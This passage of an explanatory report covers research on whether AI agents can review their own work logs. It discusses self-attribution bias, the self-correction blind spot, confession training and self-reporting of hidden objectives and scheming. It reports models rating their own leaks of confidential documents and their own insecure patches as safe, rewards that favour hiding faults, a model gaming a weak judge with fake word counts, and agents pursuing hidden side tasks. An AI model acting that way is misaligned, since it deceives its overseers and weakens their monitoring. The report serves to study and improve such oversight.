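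Overall ability is a poor guide to these skills. In *TraceDance* (2026), which reports on benchmarks made from the logs of deployed agents, Claude Opus 4.8 came first overall, more than 10 percentage points ahead of Kimi K3. But on tasks where an error message specified the fix and the model only had to apply it, Kimi K3 passed 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 27.8%. A company that picks its agent by the overall ranking could end up with one that often fails to apply the fix an error message specifies.

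### Fault-finding tests on agent logs

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find every error in a log. Four people with experience in software and log debugging marked 841 errors in 148 logs, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each log. Some logs came from agents that searched the web for answers and others from agents that fixed software bugs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located 54.6% of the errors in the search logs and 23.8% in the coding logs. When it had to give both the location and the category, it scored 18.3% on the search logs and 5.0% on the coding logs.

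Length was part of the problem. The average coding log had more than 600,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and three of the eight models could not process logs that long. One of the three was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had produced the coding logs, so there was no score for the only pairing in which a model would have reviewed its own logs.

In most later work, a model has to identify a single decisive step. Much of this work uses *Who&When*, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these runs, 126 are by automatically assembled teams and 58 by hand-built ones, whose logs are longer. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for GPT-5 on both groups. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested newer models on the 126 automated runs, where a random guess was right 11.9% of the time. Xu and Gao (2026), in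 *Auditing Failure Attribution*, used two other collections. In one, researchers had inserted an error into runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The other, AFTraj, includes 55 failures that agents produced on their own.

| Runs | Reviewer | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 automated runs | GPT-5 | 18.3% | *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* |
| The same 126 runs | GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | Zhao and colleagues |
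| The same 126 runs | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45.2–50.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ALFAgent, 311 runs with inserted errors | Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | Xu and Gao |
| The same 311 runs | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | Xu and Gao |
| AFTraj, 55 natural failures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | Xu and Gao |

Current models therefore find the decisive step about half the time. The two GPT rows for Who&When come from different teams that used different prompts, so part of the rise from 18.3% to 45.2% may be due to the set-up. Zhao and colleagues also cut every step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

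A score of 50% on Who&When is better than it looks, partly because its logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, nobody could reliably identify the cause from such a log. People also disagree about which step was decisive. When experts first labelled Chen and colleagues' own logs independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

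Some of the disagreement comes from how the decisive step is defined. The rule in *TRAJDEBUG* picks out entry 129 of the nightly job, where the agent forgot the holds. Chen and colleagues don't count an early mistake as decisive if a later stage is supposed to catch it. Under their definition, the decisive mistake is in the reporting stage if that stage was supposed to check the counts.

A system can also score highly by spotting signs that an error was inserted, without reviewing the log as a whole. The 311 ALFAgent runs belong to *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program on other runs. It read each step separately, yet found the faulty step in all 311 runs because the inserted errors had recognisable wording. In all but one of the runs, the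 agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when ordinary reasoning was filled in after the error. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored lower but lost at most 9 points, so their scores are more trustworthy.

These reviewers knew that the run had failed, but a self-reviewing agent usually doesn't know that or what the correct answer was, which makes its task harder in that respect. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Zhao and colleagues tested whether statistical detectors could tell failed runs from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a good detector scored about 0.82 on coding runs. But the failed coding runs were shorter, so a detector could score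 well largely by looking at length. On conversations between agents and users, the best score was 0.665.

The reviewers in these tests also mostly judged the work of other models, so the scores measure how well a model reads a log without the added difficulty of any bias towards its own output.

### The self-correction debate

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a language model can improve an answer by reconsidering it. They call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no new information. In a typical set-up, such as the one in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the model answers a question and criticises its answer. It then uses the criticism to write a new answer, keeping the original reasoning if it found no errors.

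*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports that the models of the time did not improve their reasoning answers by reviewing them on their own, and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. *Are You Sure?* (2023) also reports a drop in performance when someone merely challenged a model's answer.

A little arithmetic explains how a review can make things worse. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, m the reviewer's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Suppose that revision fixes a share r of the wrong answers that the reviewer flags and spoils a share b of the right ones it flags. The share of right answers then changes by

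w(1 − m)r − (1 − w)fb

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer misses 60% of the wrong answers and flags 15% of the right ones. It therefore flags 80 wrong answers and 120 right ones. If revision fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones, the model gains 40 right answers and loses 60. False alarms can thus do more harm than the corrections do good, and the false alarm rate matters even more for a better model. With only 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and the same reviewer, the gain is 10 and the loss about 71.

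*Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) reports more success with a prompting method that helped models identify and correct wrong answers without outside feedback. The test problems averaged 52 words, and most had a number or a name as the answer. The paper leaves much longer problems to future research, and reviewing an agent's log is one of them.

Since then, developers have changed the models themselves. *AhaPro* (2026) cites SCoRe, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself, with rewards over several turns. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they now sometimes change course there, before anyone asks them to check their work. More reasoning also seems to help a little with reading logs. When Deshpande and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 from low to high,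 its score for identifying error categories rose from 0.264 to 0.296 out of 1.

The 2023 result therefore applies to older models and doesn't establish a limit for current ones. It is still a useful warning, since *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which self-correction lowered scores on harder benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also argued that researchers should compare self-correction with generating several answers and taking the most common one. That advice still applies, because the review adds nothing if the alternative works as well with the same amount of computation.

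A log review differs from intrinsic self-correction in one important way, because the log also contains tool results.

### What a test or a count adds

A model that rereads its own text gets no new information, so a mistake that looked right before will probably look right again. A failing test or a database count gives it information from outside that text, which it can misread but can't change by reasoning.

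Outside evidence can lower both m and f in the formula. Suppose a test misses 10% of the 200 wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the 800 right ones. It flags 180 wrong answers and 8 right ones. With the same rates of repair and damage as before, the model gains 90 right answers and loses 4, whereas the second look at the text had left it with 20 fewer. Huang and colleagues accordingly recommended outside feedback wherever it is available and valid. They pointed to work in which models fixed their code after seeing the results of running it, or checked their answers with search engines and calculators.

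More recent work supports this, with some reservations. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had models judge whether a coding agent had failed through its own fault or because of a defect in the task, such as an unreliable test. The best reviewer, GPT-5.2 Codex, could run the code and the tests. Its agreement with human judges was 0.833, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 among the humans themselves. But not every model benefited from being able to run code and tests. Chen and colleagues let their reviewer rerun parts of the failed job with changes, and its accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The reviewer still has to think of the right experiment and interpret the result correctly. *AgentRx* (2026) has a failure category for agents that misread a tool's output or took in only part of it.

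A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent's change that clashed with a hidden change made by the test program. This looked like any other failure in the transcript, so an agent reading it would search its own code for a bug. Only the test program's records could show the real cause.

Tests and counts also catch only what they measure. In the nightly job, the count exposed the mistake because the database rejected three deletions. If it had accepted them, the report and the count would both have shown 412, and data under a legal hold would have been deleted.

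### Errors that suit self-review

Self-review works best when the log records both what the agent did and the information needed to check it. The simplest case is a chance slip, such as sending a batch of 512 accounts when instruction 6 allows 500. Both numbers are in the log, and the model is unlikely to make the same slip again when reading it.

Self-review also works well for omissions, provided that the agent goes through the instructions one by one and looks for a matching action. Otherwise, it may overlook the same instruction twice. In some of Deshpande and colleagues' logs, agents lost track of an instruction. One, for example, printed an entire file despite a limit of 500 characters. Nearly all the models scored zero at finding these errors. Newer models may do better, but restating the instructions before the review is an easy precaution.

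Unsupported claims are a third good target, because the agent only has to look for the tool result behind each claim. All the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested found some statements that lacked evidence, with scores between 0.14 and 0.59 out of 1. Results also varied widely in a category that *TraceDance* calls "test-claim grounding", where GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60.2% of cases and no other model passed more than 39.5%. If this category measures what its name suggests, even the best model mishandled claims about tests in about two out of five cases.

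### Errors that it tends to miss

Self-review is much worse at catching a misread task. Instruction 2 tells the agent to mark an account as closed if its owner has asked to leave. Suppose the agent also applies this to customers who asked to leave the mailing list. In step 1 of the review, it will probably repeat the same misunderstanding when it restates the instruction, so every wrongful closure will match the restatement. Someone in customer support would notice the mistake immediately.

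An agent can't find a false premise in its prompt just by reading its log correctly. For example, the prompt might state that the list of legal holds is up to date when last night's update failed. The agent followed its instructions, its claims match the tool results, and nothing in the log contradicts the prompt. To find the error, the agent would have to check the premise against another source, such as the legal team's own records.

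Telling the agent to be suspicious of its instructions brings a different risk, that it may blame them for its own mistakes. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the weaker models blamed the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent that had failed. When a self-reviewing agent reports a faulty instruction, the report can look the same whether the agent is right or making excuses, so the team that wrote the instruction should decide.

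The last weak spot is a gap in the log, because the agent can't compare an action with an entry that isn't there. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their logs, accuracy in finding the decisive step fell from 30% to 17%. When Xu and Gao removed the chain of thought from the ALFAgent logs, the scores of three models fell by 42 to 46 points. Many of the inserted errors were in the reasoning, so the loss would probably be smaller for an ordinary log, but it is still a reason to keep the chain of thought at least until the review is over. The agent can search for some gaps, such as a tool call with no result, and list them as open questions, but it can't find an action that left no trace.

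## Does an AI judge its own work more leniently?

In the March 2026 preprint *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues report that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own, a tendency they call *self-attribution bias*. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

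### How the experiment worked

A conversation with a language model alternates between user turns, which contain what a person or program sends, and assistant turns, which contain what the model wrote. The researchers had models rate actions in three formats:

| Format | Where the action appears | When the model rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a user turn of a new conversation, usually with no author named | In its reply |
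| Later turn | In the model's own earlier turn | After a follow-up question |
| Same turn | In the model's own current turn | Straight after writing the action |

If a model rates the same action differently in two formats, the quality of the action can't be the reason.

The paper gives a total of ten models but lists eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

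In the first coding task, models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and rated how correct the patches were. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. For the second coding task, they planted comments in the code that were made to look like notes from its maintainers and encouraged unsafe programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comment, and asked models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

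The computer-use tasks covered 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and a simulated company mailbox in which an assistant threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### The code-correctness results

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

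Suppose a model rates three correct patches 9, 8 and 7, and three wrong ones 6, 4 and 2. The correct patch scores higher in all nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong patch, so the AUROC is 1. If the model adds two points to each wrong patch, their ratings become 8, 6 and 4. The correct patch then scores higher in seven pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one. The AUROC counts a tie as half, so it falls to 7.5 / 9, or 0.83. If the model had added one point to all six patches, the AUROC would have stayed at 1. A fall in AUROC therefore shows that the leniency was uneven.

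| Format, with the model rating its own patches | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | 1 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

The paper reports these values consistently but is unclear about which model they describe. According to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code for comparison, but the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor. Either way, the values are for a single model, not an average over all ten.

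The baseline of 0.99 is also very high, and a company should not expect its agent to start that high on ordinary work. Commenting on *Self-Attribution Bias*, the post on the forum LessWrong that presents the paper, a reader pointed out that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The reader wondered whether the benchmark was too easy or the models were poor judges.

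### Unsafe code and risky actions

Ratings rose more for wrong code than for correct code, which is why the AUROC fell. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment. Every such patch contained a security flaw, so each approval was a mistake.

In the mailbox task, a Claude model sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but at 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction also occurred, but they were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports a less extreme example, in which models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers had forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation.

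According to the paper's conclusion, the bias is strongest when the model writes and rates in the same turn, and the AUROC results are consistent with this. However, the later-turn format did more harm for approvals of insecure patches, so asking the agent a follow-up question after it finishes is not a safeguard.

The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. It weakened in some cases with longer reasoning, which they tentatively attribute to the exchange then looking less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

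### Telling the model that it is the author

In this experiment, stating who wrote a patch had little effect by itself. When insecure patches stayed in the user's turn and only the named author changed, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own turn.

Other experiments found that telling a model who wrote something can change its judgments. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling work as the judge's own or as someone else's shifted scores in both directions, for both selections of story material and full-length research proposals. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models answered questions and then read a counterargument. They changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, if the prompt claimed that they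 had written the counterargument in an earlier session. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar effect on judgments about moral dilemmas and traced it to the word "your" in the prompt. The effect was much weaker in newer models.

These tasks differ a lot from rating a patch, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. A company can avoid the issue by not naming the author in the review prompt, which takes no extra work.

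### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of good and bad actions, because they can label the collection once and reuse it for every new model. But the model being tested didn't produce those actions. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias was often weak or absent in such tests, even when they placed the action in the model's own turn. On code correctness, both self-review formats scored 0.99 in these tests, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 when the model reviewed its own patches.

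Suppose a company tests its agent on 100 wrong patches from a public collection, presenting them as the agent's own earlier work, and the agent rates 95 of them below 6. The company then lets the agent merge any patch it rates 6 or higher, expecting about 5% of wrong patches to get through. In real use, the agent rates patches it has just written. If it gives its own wrong patches two extra points, those that would have scored 4 or 5 also pass, so more than 5% may get through.

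A better test uses actions the agent itself produced, in the format the company will use in practice. But someone then has to label new examples whenever the model changes, which is slow and expensive.

The bias can appear even with fixed examples. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, all of them fixed, models rated many actions as less risky when the conversation presented the actions as their own. Results for essays that the rating model hadn't written are harder to interpret. In the paper's table, seven of ten models were on average harsher on essays presented as their own, although the text describes lenient shifts as more common. The methods section also rules out same-turn results for work the rater didn't write, but the 0.99 reported for the same-turn format is such a result. None of this affects the central comparison, which is between formats on a model's own patches.

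### Self-preference is a different bias

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models or people. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same text differently depending on whether the text is attributed to it.

The main experiment is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Three models, including GPT-4, compared summaries written by themselves, other models and people, and also scored them individually. For the individual scores, the researchers divided the other summary's rating by the sum of both ratings. If GPT-4 gave the other summary 2 points and its own 3, the result was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. A result below 0.5 meant that the model preferred its own summary. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people.

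The models could also tell their own summaries from others more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with this ability. To test whether recognition causes the preference, they also trained models on other properties that might have explained the link.

At least part of self-preference has a benign explanation, because a stronger model may choose its own answers when they are better. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that beats a much weaker rival every time could correctly prefer its own answer every time and still look biased. A model that can't solve a hard question may also pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, which can look like self-preference when the answer is its own. After the researchers controlled for this across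 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for using the models under comparison as judges, which meant that each judge assessed a different set of rivals. Khullar and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that self-preference is disproportionately harmful when the model's own answer is wrong. So self-preference seems real but smaller than the early results suggested.

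None of this explains away self-attribution bias, because there the same patch is being judged and its quality doesn't differ. The two biases also affect different decisions. Self-preference matters if a company asks its agent to choose between the agent's own solution and a supplier's. A review of the nightly log covers only one run, so the relevant risk is self-attribution bias.

### The self-correction blind spot

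A model can also fail to correct a mistake in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) calls this the "self-correction blind spot". The test puts the same error, such as the answer 3 to the question of what 1 + 1 makes, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and the model then continues from there. If it corrects the user but not itself, the failure can't be explained by a lack of knowledge.

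Tsui measures the gap as

B = 1 − P(own) / P(user)

Here P(own) is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and P(user) is the share after the same error in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open-source models, which did not write out long reasoning before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

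Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The likely cause is that ordinary training examples contain polished answers and almost never show anyone noticing and correcting a mistake. When Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 examples that did include corrections, its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many such corrections, had almost no blind spot, and some did better with errors in their own replies than with errors from other sources. Researchers still disagree about how complete this explanation is. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) maintains that nobody has formally explained why producing text makes a model worse at detecting errors in it.

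The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in practice. Tsui also collected real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models could have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, in which case presenting them as a user's errors wouldn't help.

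In Tsui's tests of the blind spot, models had to notice the error unprompted as they carried on writing, while Khullar and colleagues tested self-attribution bias by explicitly asking for a rating. This difference may be why planted errors were enough to produce the blind spot, whereas self-attribution bias was strongest for a model's own work. For an agent, the blind spot is mainly a problem during the job, when the agent might build on an early mistake, because at the review it is told to look for errors.

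### Reviewing the log in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend judging the transcript and the action in a new conversation instead of the original one. The company in the example could add a question to the session that ran the customer-data job, or it could paste the log into a new session with the same model. The follow-up question is cheaper because the provider can reuse stored computation from the conversation. In a new session, the model has to process the whole log again, which is expensive if the log runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

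In the new session, the log should appear in the user's turn as material to judge. A prompt such as "Here is the log of an agent's run. List every action that broke an instruction" is better than "Check your work", because "your" identifies the reviewer as the author.

The model might recognise its own style in the log and become more lenient. This seems to be a minor problem, at least for code. In the LessWrong discussion, the researchers said that models in the baseline format showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches compared with those of other models. A reader also asked how much of the bias comes from the work that led up to the action, and how much from having the same content in the conversation twice. The paper leaves the cause of the bias to future work.

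*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly tested review in a fresh session, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model had produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, and Song planted five errors in each. As in Song's comparison of different models, the score combines how many of the errors were found with how many of the findings were correct.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Score |
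|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The finished work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Both found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors, though the fresh session produced fewer findings that matched no planted error (3.1 per piece compared with 4.2). A reviewer of a work log has to see the instructions, so the closest comparison is the fresh session that was given the request. That version had no advantage over a single same-session review.

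These results are fragile. The fresh session came first in only one of three runs. Song excluded one run of the same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results, so the model may not have produced them. With that run included, the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives significantly. Song reused these sessions as baselines in the later comparison of different models, so the same doubt applies there.

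Song's weak result doesn't refute Khullar and colleagues. Song planted the errors, and self-attribution bias is often small for errors the model didn't make. The experiments also measured different skills, and rating a patch correctly is easier than finding five unknown errors in it. A fresh session probably makes a reviewer stricter about the problems it finds, without helping it find many more.

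### Newer models and longer logs

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the self-attribution experiment, and the models it tested are at least a year old. The closest evidence on newer models is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked several Claude models to score the safety of an agent's behaviour in synthetic transcripts, some of which included unacceptable actions such as the agent raising its own permissions. A small Claude model that wasn't among the graders had written all the transcripts, but the prompt attributed each one either to Claude or to another developer's model.

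Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and an early version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Progress was uneven, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four variants of the test.

This is reassuring about authorship labels, but it doesn't show that self-attribution bias has gone. Khullar and colleagues had already found that stated authorship mattered little in older models. Anthropic's graders read transcripts they hadn't produced, so they never had to judge an action from their own earlier turn. A convincing test would have current models carry out tasks, then rate their actions both as their own earlier turns and in a transcript.

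Such a test should also use long jobs. Khullar and colleagues mostly had models rate a single patch or action, and acknowledge that they did not study realistic multi-turn conversations. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) similarly criticises earlier work on self-evaluation for mostly comparing fixed pairs of answers. Over a night of several hundred actions, the bias could grow as the agent becomes more committed to its plan, or fade as early actions move further back in the conversation. Many harnesses also summarise old parts of a long conversation to save space, and nobody knows how a model judges an action that it sees only in its own summary.

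Models also differ in how strictly they apply a standard. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), twelve models flagged places where they had inferred too much about a user, and a separate judge checked them for the same error. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest error rate, 13.0%, but had the highest according to the judge, 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 reported 58.2%, and the judge put it at 43.1%. Across all twelve, models that reported fewer errors tended to have more by the judge's count, although the sample is too small to measure this precisely. Comparing how many mistakes two agents report is therefore a poor way for a company to choose between them.

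A new session with the same model removes the framing but does not change what the model knows, so it may well misread an instruction the same way the agent did. Even a different model may make the same error. A reviewer in a separate session can also adopt the agent's viewpoint, as an analysis model did in one 2026 review of real agent logs.

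## Can an AI be trained to report its own violations?

Moving a review to a fresh session may make a model less lenient, but it may also lose information. As a language model reads and writes, it computes internal values called activations, which carry information from earlier parts of a conversation to later ones. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its own answer in the same conversation still has access to the activations behind that answer. It could therefore use reasoning that it never wrote down, even in its chain of thought, while an outside checker has only the log.

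In the nightly job, for example, the log shows that the agent's figure of 412 erased accounts was wrong, but not whether the agent misread the database's reply or ignored it. If the agent's activations contain information about which happened, only the agent can report it.

This argument from privileged information is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it yet. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments that found causal links between models' reports about themselves and their internal states. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI had not yet measured whether models report more accurately on their own transcripts than on other models'. Any gain would also have to outweigh self-attribution bias, which the original conversation brings out.

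### Why a model might learn to hide a fault

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a grader gives an agent's morning report one point if the job looks complete and none if the agent reports a failure. An agent that broke an instruction then gets no points for reporting it, but gets 0.3 points on average for hiding it, even if the grader catches 70% of omitted faults.

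Real rewards are more complicated, but they can have the same effect. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a single reward has to cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, style and more, and some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Rewards based on automatic tests don't remove the problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training on them teaches a model to make claims it can't support, and offers a way to predict this before training starts. Its experiments used small open models, so nobody knows whether the result holds for large ones.

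### How the confessions method works

OpenAI's answer is to have the model write two outputs and to reward them separately. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message asks the model for a *confession*, a separate report on that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
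4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, including whether it covers the uncertainties.
5. That score affects only the confession, so an admission can't lower the reward for the answer.

Instruction 12 of the nightly job asks for a similar report, a list of every instruction that the run didn't carry out, but the training is different. If one grade covers both the night's work and the list, a shorter list earns a higher grade.

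The reward model doesn't require ground truth, so the model being trained might deceive it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose the reward model accepts a false denial half the time. An honest admission then earns more reward on average if it is accepted more than half the time. It probably will be, because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated, and checking one specific claim is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

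OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The tasks specified the number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the real count was, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the wrong answers. Meanwhile, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly every failure.

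A wrong word count is easy to confirm once someone points it out, so this was a favourable case. With a subtle fault, the judge might accept a denial 99% of the time because it misses the fault, but an honest explanation only 90% of the time because it doesn't always understand the explanation. The same reasoning would then favour denial.

### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI evaluated the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as hallucination and cheating on tests, and reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4%. This is the probability that the model violates an instruction and then doesn't confess. It is easy to mistake for the miss rate, the share of violations that go unconfessed, which can be far higher. Two invented models show the difference:

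| In 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500 | 50 |
| Confessed | 456 | 6 |
| Not confessed | 44 | 44 |
| Violated and did not confess, as a share of all answers | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Miss rate | 8.8% | 88% |

Model B hides almost everything it does wrong, and gets the same 4.4% because it rarely does anything wrong.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives real figures for five hallucination tests:

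| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of cases, including 2.9% in which it didn't confess, so the miss rate was 2.9 / 42.1, or 6.9%. It didn't hallucinate in 53.2% of cases, including 11.0% in which it confessed anyway, so the false alarm rate was 11.0 / 53.2, or about 21%. Both rates are approximate because the shares for the four outcomes add up to only 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the rest.

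The miss rate was higher elsewhere. The same summary reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 evaluations, and to fewer than half in the other. A Particle.news digest, *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior*, gives the average probability of a confession as 74.3%. If that refers to cases where the model had done something wrong, about a quarter of violations went unconfessed on average. That figure is more useful than 4.4% to a company deciding whether to rely on confessions.

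### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

Confession training uses reinforcement learning on a large model. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried a method they call self-report fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, a user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations, including the wrong answers, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

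They then tested whether the habit carried over to a very different situation. In four long tasks, the system prompt gave the model a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors but use only American Airlines, even though that airline's flights were far more expensive. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

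They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of admissions that were true) and recall R (the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0. The trained model's F1 score was 0.98, and it wrongly claimed a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases without one. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

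What the model learned depended heavily on the training examples. When the researchers trained it only to admit mistakes that someone else had written into its answers, follow-up questions no longer recovered any details. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers largely destroyed the effect, but training it to say what it apparently believed preserved much of it. So the training seems to have worked by teaching the model to report its own view, even when that view was mistaken.

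These results are weaker evidence about reporting violations than the scores suggest. The model admitted what its prompt had told it to do, whether or not it had followed those instructions. Answering honestly also required disobeying the order to keep the objective secret, and the training made the model less obedient in general. It followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

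In one variation that bears on privileged information, they had the trained model answer questions about runs by the original GPT-4.1 instead of its own. It detected hidden objectives slightly less well and recovered noticeably fewer details. A model that knows more about its own runs would show this pattern. But it still detected hidden objectives well, so the text alone must have supplied most of what it needed for detection.

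### Reporting during the job

The methods so far rely on questioning the model after it has finished. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) train agents to call a tool named `report_scheming()` to report a violation while they are committing it. A company could connect the tool to an alarm or have it stop the job.

The researchers first instructed agents in 45 artificial environments to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. A labelling step identified each tool call that served the side task, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool next to it. They then trained each model on about 400 pairs of contrasting runs. They aimed to make the agent report its misconduct almost automatically, without changing its goals or making it more honest in general.

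They tested three models in 15 other environments, which covered programming, system administration and office work. Their main measure was

P(violation succeeds) × P(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds)

| Model | Before | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
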